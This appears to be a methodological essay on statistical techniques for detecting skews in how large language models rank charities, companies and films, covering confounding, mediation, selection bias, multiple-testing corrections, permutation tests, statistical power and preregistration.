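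The usual measures of size are annual income, total assets and number of staff, and they can put organizations in different orders. A grant-making foundation may have billions in assets and thirty employees, while a home-care charity may have thousands of employees and few assets. Researchers normally take the logarithm of the measure, because otherwise a few very large organizations would determine the slope. With logarithms to base 10, a coefficient of 3 means that a tenfold increase in income goes with a gain of three places, whether the increase is from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an organization with no income in the chosen year needs its own category. The figures should come from the years that the model's training text covers rather than from the latest annual report.

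In the Qwen models, the strongest correlates of preference included market value, free cash flow and the number of shares. The number of shares is an odd measure of size, since a company can double it by splitting each share in two, without growing. Dimino and colleagues calculated each correlation separately, so their results can't show whether the models respond to size or to the fame that usually comes with it.

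### Founding date, politics and geography

Mergers make founding dates ambiguous. Cancer Research UK was formed in 2002 by the merger of two charities, the older of which was founded in 1902. Survivorship is a larger problem. The old charities in any current list are those that did not close, so they may be better than the average charity of their generation, and a model that ranks them highly may be responding to quality that the experts' scores do not capture. Charities founded after the model's training text ends are best left out, because the model can rank them only by their names.

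The effect of age also may not be steady. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which film they preferred in pairs drawn from 200, and divided the films into four periods. Compared with films of the same type from before 1960, those from the 1960s and 1970s scored 0.43 standard deviations higher, those from the 1980s and 1990s 0.62 higher, and those since 2000 only 0.35 higher, so a single slope for age would have missed the peak.

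Political association is the hardest attribute to record. There are three common sources:

- **Donation records.** Campaigns for federal office in the United States must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so a researcher can calculate how an organization's staff divide their donations between the parties. This describes the staff and not the organization, and small charities may have no donors at all.
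- **Audience.** Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, used scores based on whether Democrats or Republicans share an outlet's articles, which were available for 2,683 of their 7,523 outlets.
- **Stated cause.** A researcher can classify a gun-rights group as conservative and an abortion-rights group as liberal. But this makes politics partly a function of sector, and the regression will struggle to separate them.

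All three leave most organizations without a score. Entering zero for the missing scores would treat organizations whose politics are unknown as if they were known to be moderate. A separate "unknown" category avoids this mistake, but the obscure organizations will probably fall into it, so its coefficient will partly measure fame.

Geography can mean where an organization has its headquarters or where it works. GiveDirectly has its headquarters in New York and sends money to poor households in several African countries. A model that favours American organizations would rank it too high, and one that neglects African causes would rank it too low, so the researcher should record both places. For companies, geography can also mean the country of registration, which many choose for tax reasons while doing little business there. The researcher needs to group countries that have only two or three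 organizations, for instance by region or average income, and should choose the groups before seeing the results.

### Media exposure

Media exposure is a proxy for how much of a model's training text is about an organization, which researchers usually can't observe. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its training text is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occur in that text, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They compared the counts with views of each subject's Wikipedia page, a common measure of fame. For organizations, the rank correlation was .73.

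This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the 400 organizations were the 200 with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest, out of a sample of 5,000. Even if page views had only separated those two groups and ordered the organizations randomly within each, the correlation would have been .75. Within the groups, it was .12 for the obscure organizations and .28 for the well-known ones. Page views therefore separate well-known organizations from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two well-known charities appears more in the model's training data.

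Asking the larger OLMo model which of two organizations was more popular gave a somewhat better measure, with correlations of .38 among obscure organizations and .43 among well-known ones. But its answers may also reflect how much it favors each organization, which is what the study is trying to explain.

Counting how often a name appears is reliable only if the name refers to one thing. The British charities Mind, Shelter and Crisis have names that are also ordinary words, so a simple count would make them look more famous than they are. Mozafari and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous alternative names, such as "us" for the United States. They also stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when the training text ends, because later fame could not have influenced the model. Web traffic avoids the problem of ambiguous names, and Yang and Menczer took the popularity of news sites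 from Tranco, a public ranking of websites. For charities, though, traffic may be misleading, since a hospital's appointments page can attract many visitors without anyone writing about the hospital.

The language of the coverage also matters. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language Blind Spot*, asked three models with web search about 66 brands from eleven European countries, in twelve languages. When the questions asked for the leading companies in a market, switching from English to the brand's home language raised the share of answers naming the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands but only 15 for international ones. Żatuchin works for a company that measures how brands appear in AI answers. He also sorted the brands into local and international by hand, but the difference is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain. Because the models searched the web, the difference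 reflects the pages they found as well as their training.

A count of English articles would badly understate what a model draws on when someone asks about a Lithuanian company in Lithuanian. Counting articles separately for each language or country avoids this problem. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) did so in *When LLMs Go Abroad* and found an average of 26.9 Chinese articles and 1.7 American ones per Chinese company.

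### Labels from a language model

The model under test should never be used to code the organizations' attributes, even though coding several hundred by hand is tedious. Suppose its high overall rating of some charities leads it to label them "nonpartisan", while its low rating of similar charities leads it to label them "political". The regression will then find that the model ranks political charities lower, even if politics has no effect on its rankings, because the overall rating affects both the labels and the rankings.

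It is safer to label the organizations with a different model from the one being tested. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used GPT-5.1 to produce a list of 1,200 companies, balanced across ten industries and varied in region and ownership, and then tested models from other developers. They checked 200 of the companies by hand and found no errors, which makes an error rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But industry and region are easy to check against records. Whether a charity is political is often a matter of judgement, and models trained on much of the same text may share prejudices about it, so labels of that kind should come from people who have not seen the model's ranking.

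### How one attribute gets the credit for another

Confounding is the mixing of one attribute's effect with that of another that goes with it. Suppose that the model's view of a charity depends on media exposure and not at all on size. Hold the expert rank constant and measure everything else in standard deviations. One unit of exposure raises the model's view by .4, and exposure and size correlate at .7. A charity that is one unit larger than average will then have .7 units more exposure, on average, which raises the model's view of it by

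$$0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$$

A regression that includes size but leaves out exposure will report .28 as the effect of size.

This error is called omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe it as the omitted attribute's "impact times its imbalance". The impact is its relationship with the outcome when the other attributes are held constant, here .4. The imbalance is the average difference in the omitted attribute between organizations that are one unit apart on the included one, here .7. If either is zero, there is no bias. The bias can also hide a real effect. If the model marked charities down by .28 for each unit of size, the bias would cancel out that penalty and size would seem not to matter.

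Adding exposure to the regression removes the bias only if exposure is measured accurately. If the researcher uses page views, which correlate at .73 with real exposure, and the errors in page views are unrelated to size, the estimated effect of size will still be .18. If the correlation is only .28, as it is among the well-known organizations in the OLMo data, the estimate is .27, and the control removes almost none of the bias. A size effect that remains after controlling for exposure is therefore weak evidence that size itself influences the model's rankings.

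### Why including both makes the estimates less certain

Even with perfect measurement, the correlation between two attributes makes their coefficients less precise when the regression includes both. If the attributes correlate at r, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For a correlation of .7, this is 1/.51, or 1.96. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it rises by 40%, and the researcher needs about twice as many organizations to get the same precision. Compared with the regression that left out exposure, the standard error in this example rises by only 34%, because exposure also explains some of the scatter in the model's ranking.

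When size and exposure are strongly correlated (collinearity), estimates of their separate effects are less precise because few charities are high on one and low on the other. To separate the effects, a researcher needs large charities that get little coverage and small ones that are famous. If both attributes follow a bell curve and correlate at .7, a list of 500 charities will contain about one in the top fifth by size and the bottom fifth by exposure.

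Jee and Shaw measured each film's visibility by the number of people who had rated it on IMDb, then tried adding the number of edits to its Wikipedia page. The two measures had an extreme correlation of .93. The diagnostics imply that including both made the standard errors about three times as large as they would have been with unrelated measures, so Jee and Shaw left the edits out of their final regression. Dropping one variable loses little information when both measure the same thing, and averaging them into one index would also have worked.

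Size and media exposure are different attributes, so dropping one would bring back the omitted-variable bias. It is better to keep both and also test them jointly. When the attributes correlate at .7, the errors in their two coefficients correlate at −.7, so if one estimate is too high, the other is probably too low, and their sum is estimated more precisely than either. Researchers may therefore be able to establish that a model favours large, famous charities, but not how much of that is due to size.

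### Total and direct effects

Whether the .28 is an error depends on why size and exposure go together. The possible causal paths can be drawn as three arrows. The first runs from size to media coverage, because large charities do more that is worth reporting and can pay press officers. The second runs from coverage to the model's assessment, because the model learned from the coverage. The third runs directly from size to the model's assessment and represents any influence that does not pass through coverage.

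In this diagram, coverage is a mediator, meaning that it transmits part of the effect of size. The direct effect of size is what flows along the third arrow, and the total effect also includes what flows through coverage. Both regressions are correct, but the one without coverage estimates the total effect (.28 in the example) and the one with coverage estimates the direct effect (zero). *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains that a researcher who wants the total effect and controls for a mediator will block the effect of interest.

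If the first arrow is reversed, so that publicity brings in donations and makes charities large, then coverage is a confounder and the .28 is spurious. The data would look the same in both cases, so no regression on them could show which way the arrow points. For charities it probably points both ways, since famous appeals raise money and money pays for publicity. The total effect of size would then be between zero and .28.

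Anyone who cares about where donations go will usually want the total effect. If donors who consult a chatbot neglect small charities, those charities lose the money whether the reason is their size or their lack of press coverage. A developer who wants to correct the model needs the direct effect. If the direct effect is close to zero, giving the model more information about small charities may solve the problem, but if it is large, more information is less likely to help.

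The direct effect is harder to estimate, because controlling for coverage can create a new bias. Suppose some charities have a celebrity patron that the researcher hasn't recorded, and patrons are equally common among large and small charities. A patron increases coverage and also improves the model's rating directly. Among charities with the same amount of coverage, the small ones will more often have a patron, because they need another source of coverage to match the large ones. Small size will then appear to improve the model's rating, when the patrons are responsible. If patronage adds .5 to coverage and .3 directly to the rating, in the same units as before, the estimated direct effect of size will be −.21 when the true effect is zero. The total effect of size, estimated without controlling for coverage, will still be correct.

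Cinelli and colleagues report that babies of smokers are more likely to die than other babies, but that among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers are less likely to die. A possible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is underweight, the cause must be something other than smoking, such as a birth defect, and that may be more dangerous.

The study of films shows how much a control can change the result. It covered 40 films with both critical acclaim and commercial success, 80 with acclaim only and 80 with success only. Jee and Shaw estimated how much the acclaim-only films and the success-only films each differed in strength from the films with both, in standard deviations, and added one control at a time.

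| Controls | Acclaim only | Success only |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.22 | −1.19 |
| Period | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| Period and number of votes | +0.64 | −0.80 |
| Period, number of votes and average rating | +0.55 | −0.15 |

Without controls, the models slightly favored acclaimed hits over acclaimed films that had not been hits. Controlling for the number of votes reversed this. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the change in the gap between the groups (0.78) equals the coefficient on the natural logarithm of votes (0.235) times the difference in log votes between the groups. That difference must therefore be 0.78/0.235, or 3.3, so acclaimed hits had about 27 times as many votes as other acclaimed films of the same period.

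The +0.64 figure can't be treated as the true preference and −0.14 as a distortion of it, because a hit attracts votes by being widely seen, and controlling for votes therefore removes part of the effect of success. The control also requires estimating how the models would compare an obscure masterpiece with a hit that had equally few votes, and hardly any such hits can exist. The median was 26,432 votes for the obscure masterpieces and 1,242,591 for the hits, so the estimate depends heavily on extending a straight line beyond the data. Jee and Shaw offer three possible reasons for the reversal, which their design can't distinguish: success may add nothing once a film has acclaim, a lack of coverage may have held the obscure films back, or the models may rate films lower for being commercial.

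### Which organizations enter the data

An organization has a rank residual only if the experts rated it and the model returned a rank for it. This selection can create a correlation that does not exist among organizations in general.

Suppose there are 400 charities, half of them large and half of them good, and size is unrelated to quality. Evaluators rate every large charity because donors ask about it, but rate small ones only if they are good. This leaves out the 100 charities that are small and bad. Of the 300 that remain, half of the large ones are good and all of the small ones are, so size and quality correlate at −.5. If the model's ranking reflects quality that the experts' scores miss, the small charities will have higher residuals on average than the large ones. The researcher will report a skew toward small charities, although size itself has no effect on the model's ranking.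 In a causal diagram, being rated is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and looking only at rated charities makes size and quality appear related.

Leaving out organizations that some models don't rate can also hide a skew. Yang and Menczer told eight models to answer −1 for any news site they did not know. The models declined to rate less popular sites more often, and larger models declined more often than smaller ones in the same family. Only 3,606 of the 7,523 sites (48%) were rated by all eight models. If a researcher keeps only those sites, most will be fairly well known, so media exposure will vary less and any effect it has will be harder to detect.

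Slama and colleagues forced an answer by supplying its opening words. This keeps obscure organizations in the data but does not give the model any knowledge of them. Even an unforced answer may be about the wrong organization. Five of the eight models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. The regression would then pair one organization's attributes with the model's opinion of another. Asking the model to describe each organization before ranking it would help catch such errors.

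No method fully corrects for selection, but a researcher can at least compare the organizations that dropped out with those that stayed, using attributes known for both, such as income and country. If the two groups differ a great deal, the conclusions apply only to organizations like those that stayed.

### Matching and interactions

Matching is an alternative to adding controls. The researcher pairs each large charity with a small one in the same sector that has a similar expert rank and similar media exposure, then compares the model's ranks within each pair. This does not require a straight-line relationship between exposure and the model's ranks, and it shows where comparisons are impossible. The largest charities will often have no match, because no small charity is equally famous. Dropping them makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to medium-sized charities.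 Matching also doesn't account for unrecorded attributes, and matching on exposure still estimates the direct effect of size, not its total effect.

An interaction allows the effect of one attribute to depend on another. In the results on European brands, for example, the query language had a much larger effect for local brands than for international ones. Similarly, a model might favour large charities only among those that appear rarely in its training data, perhaps because it relies on size when it has little other information. Adding the product of size and exposure to the regression would test this, but would again reduce precision. If size and exposure are both yes-or-no attributes, unrelated and evenly split, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the effect of size, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many organizations.

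### Sensitivity to what nobody measured

Researchers can control only for attributes they have recorded. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare the numerical properties of things, controlled for each item's popularity, the order of the two names, word associations and the model's own knowledge. It warns that these controls protect only against the cues the researchers observed.

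Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured attribute would have to be to overturn the result. Cinelli and Hazlett propose a single figure, the robustness value, which a reader can calculate from an ordinary regression table. Divide the coefficient by its standard error to get t, and divide t by the square root of the degrees of freedom to get f. The robustness value is then

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

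Suppose the coefficient on size has a t of 3 with 90 degrees of freedom. Then f² is .1 and the robustness value is .27. An unmeasured attribute would reduce the effect of size to zero if it explained 27% of the variation in size and 27% of the variation in the model's ranking, after accounting for everything in the regression, but not if it explained less than 27% of both. Explaining about 10% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

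An attribute's weak link to one variable can be offset by a strong link to the other. In the earlier example, media exposure explained 49% of the variation in size but only 9% of the remaining variation in the model's ranking. Omitting an attribute that strong would account for 92% of the estimated effect here, even though 9% is far below the robustness value.

A large sample doesn't protect a result against omitted variables. With 9,000 degrees of freedom, a t of 3 is just as significant as before, but the robustness value falls to .03 because size explains a tiny share of the variation. Few researchers report this kind of check. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in 2017 in three leading political science journals that described a strategy for identifying causes without a randomized experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

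It is hard to judge whether an attribute of the required strength is likely to exist. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons with a known attribute, such as arguing that nothing unmeasured could matter as much as sector, can mislead, and they provide a formal bound instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the controls correlate with the omitted attribute. Such correlation is almost certain with charities, because unmeasured attributes such as management quality are likely to go with size, age and fame. For studies that separate direct from indirect effects, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) extends the method to confounders like the celebrity patron.

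Country and sector need particular care because many organizations share the same one. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to such shared attributes by working with group averages. If 500 charities come from 12 countries, there are only 12 averages to compare, and the countries also differ in language, wealth and how much of their writing reaches the model. A coefficient on "American" could reflect any of these differences, and adding another 500 charities from the same countries would not show which.

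## How can a real pattern be told from chance?

A regression with several attributes involves many tests at once, and some will look like findings by chance. Suppose a researcher regresses the model rank on the expert rank and six attributes: size, age, media exposure, sector (ten classes), region (four) and political association (three). With one class left out of each categorical attribute, the attributes have 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 3 + 2, or 17, coefficients. Each has a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

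If none of the attributes has any effect, each test still has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. The chance of at least one false finding in k independent tests is 1 − (1 − .05)^k. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* applies this formula to as many as ten tests, which gives 40%. For 17 tests, it gives 58%. The 17 tests are not independent, because all nine sector coefficients use the same left-out sector for comparison. This lowers the 58% somewhat, but the expected number of false findings is still 17 × .05, or 0.85.

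With five models there are 85 tests, and about four false findings are expected. These will tend to cluster because the models rank the same organizations. If the large charities in the sample happen to be unusually good in ways the experts missed, several models may show the same false preference for size, and the researcher may mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Testing each attribute as a whole, with one p-value for all nine sector coefficients together, reduces the number of tests per model from 17 to six. The chance of at least one false finding is then 26%, which is still high enough to need a correction.

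### Three corrections

Suppose the six p-values are .001, .008, .012, .030, .20 and .60. Without correction, four are significant. The table shows the threshold each p-value must meet under three common procedures.

| Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media exposure | .001 | .0083 | .0083 | .0083 |
| Size | .008 | .0083 | .0100 | .0167 |
| Region | .012 | .0083 | .0125 | .0250 |
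| Sector | .030 | .0083 | .0167 | .0333 |
| Age | .20 | .0083 | .0250 | .0417 |
| Politics | .60 | .0083 | .0500 | .0500 |
| **Findings** | | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, .0083. Only media exposure and size pass.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) proposes testing the smallest p-value first and relaxing the threshold at each step. The researcher compares .001 with .05/6, then .008 with .05/5, then .012 with .05/4, and all three are below their thresholds. The next p-value, .030, is above .05/3, so the procedure stops and the remaining three attributes do not count as findings. The threshold can rise because, if media exposure has a real effect, only five attributes are left that could produce a false finding.

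Both procedures keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, no matter how many attributes have real effects or how the tests are correlated. Holm's procedure never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni's, and Holm argued that researchers should use it wherever they use Bonferroni's. In one of his examples, with ten tests, it raised the probability of detecting both of two moderate effects from .44 to .57. It can't narrow confidence intervals, though, so Bonferroni's procedure is still useful for those.

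Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, start instead with the largest p-value. Each p-value's threshold is .05/6 times its position in the list, and the researcher looks for the largest p-value that meets its threshold. Here .60 and .20 fail, but sector's .030 is below its threshold of .0333, so sector and everything above it in the list count as findings. A p-value can therefore count even if it misses its own threshold, provided that a larger one meets its threshold.

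This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false. The 5% is an average over many studies, so two of the four findings in a single study could be false. If no attribute has any effect, every finding is false, and the procedure gives the same protection as the other two.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but attributes such as size, age and exposure are correlated. The procedure generally still works well when the tests are positively correlated. A stricter version, valid under any dependence between tests, divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6, or 2.45. In the example, only media exposure would pass the stricter version. That is fewer findings than Bonferroni gives, so the stricter version is a poor choice with six tests.

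False-discovery control suits exploration, where a few false leads are acceptable because a later study will check them. Dimino and colleagues used it to screen dozens of financial measures for correlations with their models' preferences. Holm's procedure is better for confirmation, particularly when a single false claim, such as that a named chatbot disfavours conservative charities, would do harm.

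The choice between Bonferroni's correction and false-discovery control can decide a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial in which doctors gave 421 heart attack patients one of two clot-dissolving treatments and compared 15 outcomes. The trial's report concluded that one treatment substantially reduced deaths in hospital, with a p-value of .0095. That result was not significant under Bonferroni's threshold of .0033, but it was significant under false-discovery control, where the relevant threshold was .013.

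### Which tests to count

Statisticians disagree about when it is necessary to correct for multiple testing. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, collected published advice that ranges from always correcting to never doing so. Some writers consider corrections unnecessary in exploratory work, while others consider them most important there.

Their own rule is that researchers should correct for multiple tests if, and only if, they emphasize some results because their p-values are small, and that the correction should count all the tests from which they chose those results. Someone who reports all six attributes with equal emphasis doesn't need a correction, but then can't conclude that the model favours large charities. If a researcher tests six attributes on five models and puts the most striking result in the title, the correction should cover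 all 30 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to .0017. The coefficient on the expert rank doesn't count towards the total, because the researcher would report it whatever its p-value.

This rule is harder to get around than one based on the researcher's stated hypotheses. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a company tests three doses of a drug and finds that only the third works. The company could say that it needed no correction because it had three separate hypotheses. But it would be recommending the third dose because of its p-value, so the rule requires a correction. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who tests ten sectors separately and writes only about the arms industry.

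### Shuffling the labels

The corrections depend on accurate p-values, and the usual formulas for calculating them are unreliable in small samples. A permutation test avoids these formulas. If size is unrelated to the residuals, every way of assigning the labels "large" and "small" to the organizations was equally likely, so a researcher can compare the actual result with the results of all the other assignments.

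In the example with eight organizations, A to H, the four large ones had an average residual 3.19 places higher than the four small ones. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight as large. The four large organizations are the only ones with positive residuals, so no other labeling gives a bigger difference, and only the exact reverse gives one as big in the opposite direction. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or .029.

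The p-value of 2/70, about .029, is significant for a single test but misses the Bonferroni threshold of .0083 for six attributes. It is the lowest two-sided p-value possible with four organizations in each group, so no result could have met the threshold. With five in each group there are 252 arrangements, and a perfect separation would just pass, with a p-value of 2/252, or about .0079.

Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, describe a real case of this limit. In a laboratory market experiment, traders had plenty of cash in three sessions and plenty of shares in four. The average share price was higher in every cash-rich session than in any share-rich session, but with only 35 ways to split the seven sessions into groups of three and four, the two-sided p-value was 2/35, or .057. A standard t-test on the same data gave .025, but it assumes a particular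 distribution, which seven observations can't verify.

Hundreds of organizations have too many possible arrangements to list, so a computer draws several thousand at random. The method also accounts for the fixed total of the ranks, because every arrangement uses the same residuals.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling would not change the pattern of the residuals if the attribute had no effect. This can fail in three ways:

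- **Other attributes matter.** If age affects the model's ranking and large charities are older, the labels for size are not interchangeable.
- **Organizations are related.** A model's opinion of Oxfam will influence where it places each of Oxfam's national affiliates. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns of the same problem in genetics, where ignoring the dependence between individuals makes the test invalid. Shuffling whole families of organizations together is one solution.
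- **The scatter differs between groups.** If a model ranks small charities more erratically than large ones, the test can produce too many false findings about the average, especially when the groups are unequal in number.

To separate the effect of size from that of other attributes, researchers often use the Freedman–Lane procedure, which *Three-dimensional cardiovascular imaging-genetics* applies to heart scans. The researcher regresses the model rank on every predictor except size, shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the predicted ranks, and runs the full regression on the result. After repeating the shuffle several thousand times, the researcher compares the actual statistic for size with those from the shuffled data. Methods of this kind are approximate when the regression includes other predictors, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and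 colleagues, 2014) compares them using simulations.

The test should compare the coefficient divided by its standard error, not the coefficient alone. In the example, the single regression gave a coefficient of 3.35 for size. If D, F, G and H had been the large organizations, it would have been 3.40, even though that arrangement fits the data much worse. Those four are mostly low on the expert list, so the regression can barely separate size from expert rank, and the size coefficient is very uncertain. Dividing by the standard error accounts for this uncertainty, and the actual arrangement is again the most extreme.

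### Variation explained by sector

Chance also inflates the share of variation that a categorical attribute such as sector explains. If k classes have nothing to do with the residuals of n organizations, they will still explain on average

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

of the variation. Ten sectors will explain about 13% among 72 organizations (9/71) but less than 1% among 1,200. In the extreme case where every organization has its own class, the classes explain everything.

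The remedy is a joint F-test, which compares the variation explained per coefficient with the variation left over per remaining degree of freedom:

$$F = \frac{R^2/(k-1)}{(1-R^2)/(n-k)}$$

Here R² is the share of the variation explained. If F is close to 1, the classes explain no more than random ones would. Suppose ten sectors explain 20% of the variation among 72 organizations. Then F is (.20/9)/(.80/62), or 1.72, and the p-value is about .10, so the 20% could easily be due to chance. When the regression includes other attributes, the test compares the fit with and without the sector coefficients. Its result doesn't depend on which sector the researcher left out, unlike the p-values of the separate coefficients.

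The number of companies in a comparison can be calculated from F, R² and the number of classes. The F-statistics published by Dimino and colleagues imply that only 60 to 70 of the roughly 150 companies entered the industry comparison and about 100 entered the sector comparison. With so few companies, random groups would have explained about 40% of the variation for industries, rather than the 17% expected with all 150, and about 7% for sectors.

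Subtracting the part expected by chance, and rescaling so that a perfect fit is still 100%, lowers the share of variation explained by industry from the published 52% to 67% down to 23% to 41%, and leaves 9% to 26% for sector. Industry still explains more, but by a smaller margin. For the model Qwen3-8B, industry explained 52% of the variation (p = .039) and sector explained 21% (p = .002). The sector result is stronger evidence of a real pattern, even though sector explains less of the variation, and it is the only one of the two that would survive a Bonferroni correction for eight tests (two classifications and four models).

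### How small a skew can a study detect?

A study can also miss a real skew. Its power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows the smallest correlation between an attribute and the residuals that a study can detect with 80% power, for a single test and for six tests with a Bonferroni correction.

| Organizations | One test | Six tests |
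|---|---|---|
| 36 | .45 | .54 |
| 72 | .33 | .40 |
| 1,200 | .08 | .10 |

These correlations are easier to judge when converted to places in the ranking. Suppose the model and expert rankings correlate at .7 and half of the organizations are large. With 72 organizations, a single test will reliably detect a preference for large ones only if it amounts to about ten places, or 13% of the list. With 1,200, it can detect a preference of 40 places, or 3% of the list. A preference of 5% of the list could affect many donations, but a study of 72 charities would usually miss it.

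Slama and colleagues ran a reading test with 72 entities. Because they used two sets of questions, they lowered the significance threshold to .025. For the one model that was less accurate for entities it preferred, the correlation was −.24 on the larger set (p = .044), which missed the threshold, and −.29 on the smaller set (p = .014), which passed. If the true correlation were −.24, a study of this size would detect it at that threshold only about 42% of the time, so mixed results like these are to be expected.

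A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence about whether a pattern exists. With 72 organizations and an observed correlation of .10, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.13 to .32, which includes both no skew and a substantial one. Researchers should report the interval instead of concluding that the model is unbiased.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. With 36 organizations, a sample correlation must be at least .33 to be significant at .05. If the true correlation is .15, every significant result will either be more than twice that size or have the wrong sign.

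### Repeating the prompt adds no organizations

Asking the same question many times does little to make up for a short list of organizations. Suppose noise from the model's varying answers makes up half of the variance of the residuals in a single run. Averaging five runs would then cut the standard error of the size effect by 23%, and averaging a million would cut it by 29%. Doubling the number of organizations would also cut it by 29%, with only one run each. If noise makes up just a tenth of the variance, which is more realistic for models as consistent as those the institute tested, unlimited repetition would cut the standard error by only 5%.

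Entering the repetitions as separate observations is worse. If a model gives the same ranking in all five runs, 72 organizations become 360 rows, and the software reports a standard error less than half as large as it should be. A test meant to produce false findings 5% of the time will then produce them about 38% of the time. Holt and Sullivan recommend averaging related measurements into a single observation, so an experiment with eight sessions of ten markets each has eight observations instead of 80. For rankings, this means one row per organization, however many times the researcher asked about it.

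Asking the question in different wordings shows whether the skew depends on the phrasing, though it doesn't add organizations to the sample. For example, a model might favor large charities when asked about "impact" but not when asked where to send $100. The researcher should report the coefficient for each wording as well as for the average, because opposite skews can cancel out in the average.

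### Choosing among analyses

Even a study of one attribute can involve many tests, because the researcher can reasonably run the analysis in several ways. The researcher could measure size by income, assets or staff, and give tied organizations the average rank or a random order. The regression could include or omit the largest charities, and the researcher could put charities without a political score in their own category or exclude them. The countries can also be grouped in two reasonable ways. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 48, analyses of the same question, and a researcher who tries several and reports the most convincing one has a much higher chance of a false finding than 5%.

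A specification curve shows how the results vary with these choices. The researcher runs all 48 analyses, sorts the coefficients from lowest to highest, and plots them with the choices behind each one. If nearly all the coefficients are positive and similar in magnitude, the result doesn't depend on a particular choice. If a skew appears only in the analyses that measure an organization's size by staff numbers, the finding is about staff numbers rather than size in general.

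All the analyses on the curve should estimate the same quantity. Adding a control for media exposure changes the estimate from the total effect of size to its direct effect, so analyses with and without that control belong on separate curves. Agreement among the analyses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 48 use the same organizations. If the large charities in the sample are unusual by chance, most of the estimates will shift together.

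Shuffling can account for the overlap among the 48 analyses. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats the choice among analyses as a multiple-testing problem. The researcher shuffles the data, runs all 48 analyses on the shuffled version and records the smallest p-value, then repeats this thousands of times. The corrected p-value is the proportion of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as low as the smallest real one. Because the analyses overlap, this correction is usually much milder than dividing .05 by 48.

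The guarantee applies mainly when no measure of size has an effect. If assets matter but income does not, the method might still report an effect for income. The paper argues that this would not be very misleading, since both analyses address the same loosely defined question. That argument is reasonable for three measures of size but would not be for size and politics, which are separate questions.

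### Preregistration and held-out organizations

Preregistration deals with the same problem in advance. The researcher publishes the plan before collecting the data and labels any other analysis exploratory. Slama and colleagues preregistered several of their tests, along with a rule for how many of the five models had to show an effect: fewer than two would count as no evidence that it generalizes, two as weak evidence, three as moderate and four or more as strong. Two models showed an effect on reading accuracy, so the researchers had to call the evidence weak. Without the rule, they could have emphasized either the two models that showed the effect or the three that didn't.

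The plan for a study of rank residuals should name the organizations, the edition of the expert ranking, the exact model version and the wording of the questions. It should also specify how to code each attribute, how to handle refusals, which regression to run and which correction to apply. Stating the smallest skew that would matter in practice lets readers distinguish a finding of no important skew from a study too small to detect one.

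Preregistration is easier to evade here than in a clinical trial, because anyone can easily question a chatbot before writing the plan. A held-out set of organizations gives better protection, as long as nobody looks at the model's answers about them beforehand. With 1,200 charities, a researcher could explore 800, use false-discovery control to choose the most promising attributes, and then test only those attributes on the other 400 with Holm's procedure. A single test on 400 charities can detect a correlation of about .14. Splitting a list of 72 charities in half would leave 36 for confirmation, which is enough to detect only very strong correlations.

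Affiliates of the same charity should all go into the same part of the split, or the second test will partly repeat the first. The researcher should also compute ranks separately within each part, because otherwise a held-out charity's rank depends on the charities used for exploration. A held-out set only guards against chance. If size is a proxy for media exposure in the first 800 charities, it will also be one in the remaining 400.

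### Why five models are not five replications

Finding the same skew in several models shows that it extends beyond one developer's product. This agreement is much weaker evidence that the skew isn't due to chance, because the models learned from similar text and the researcher compares them on the same organizations.

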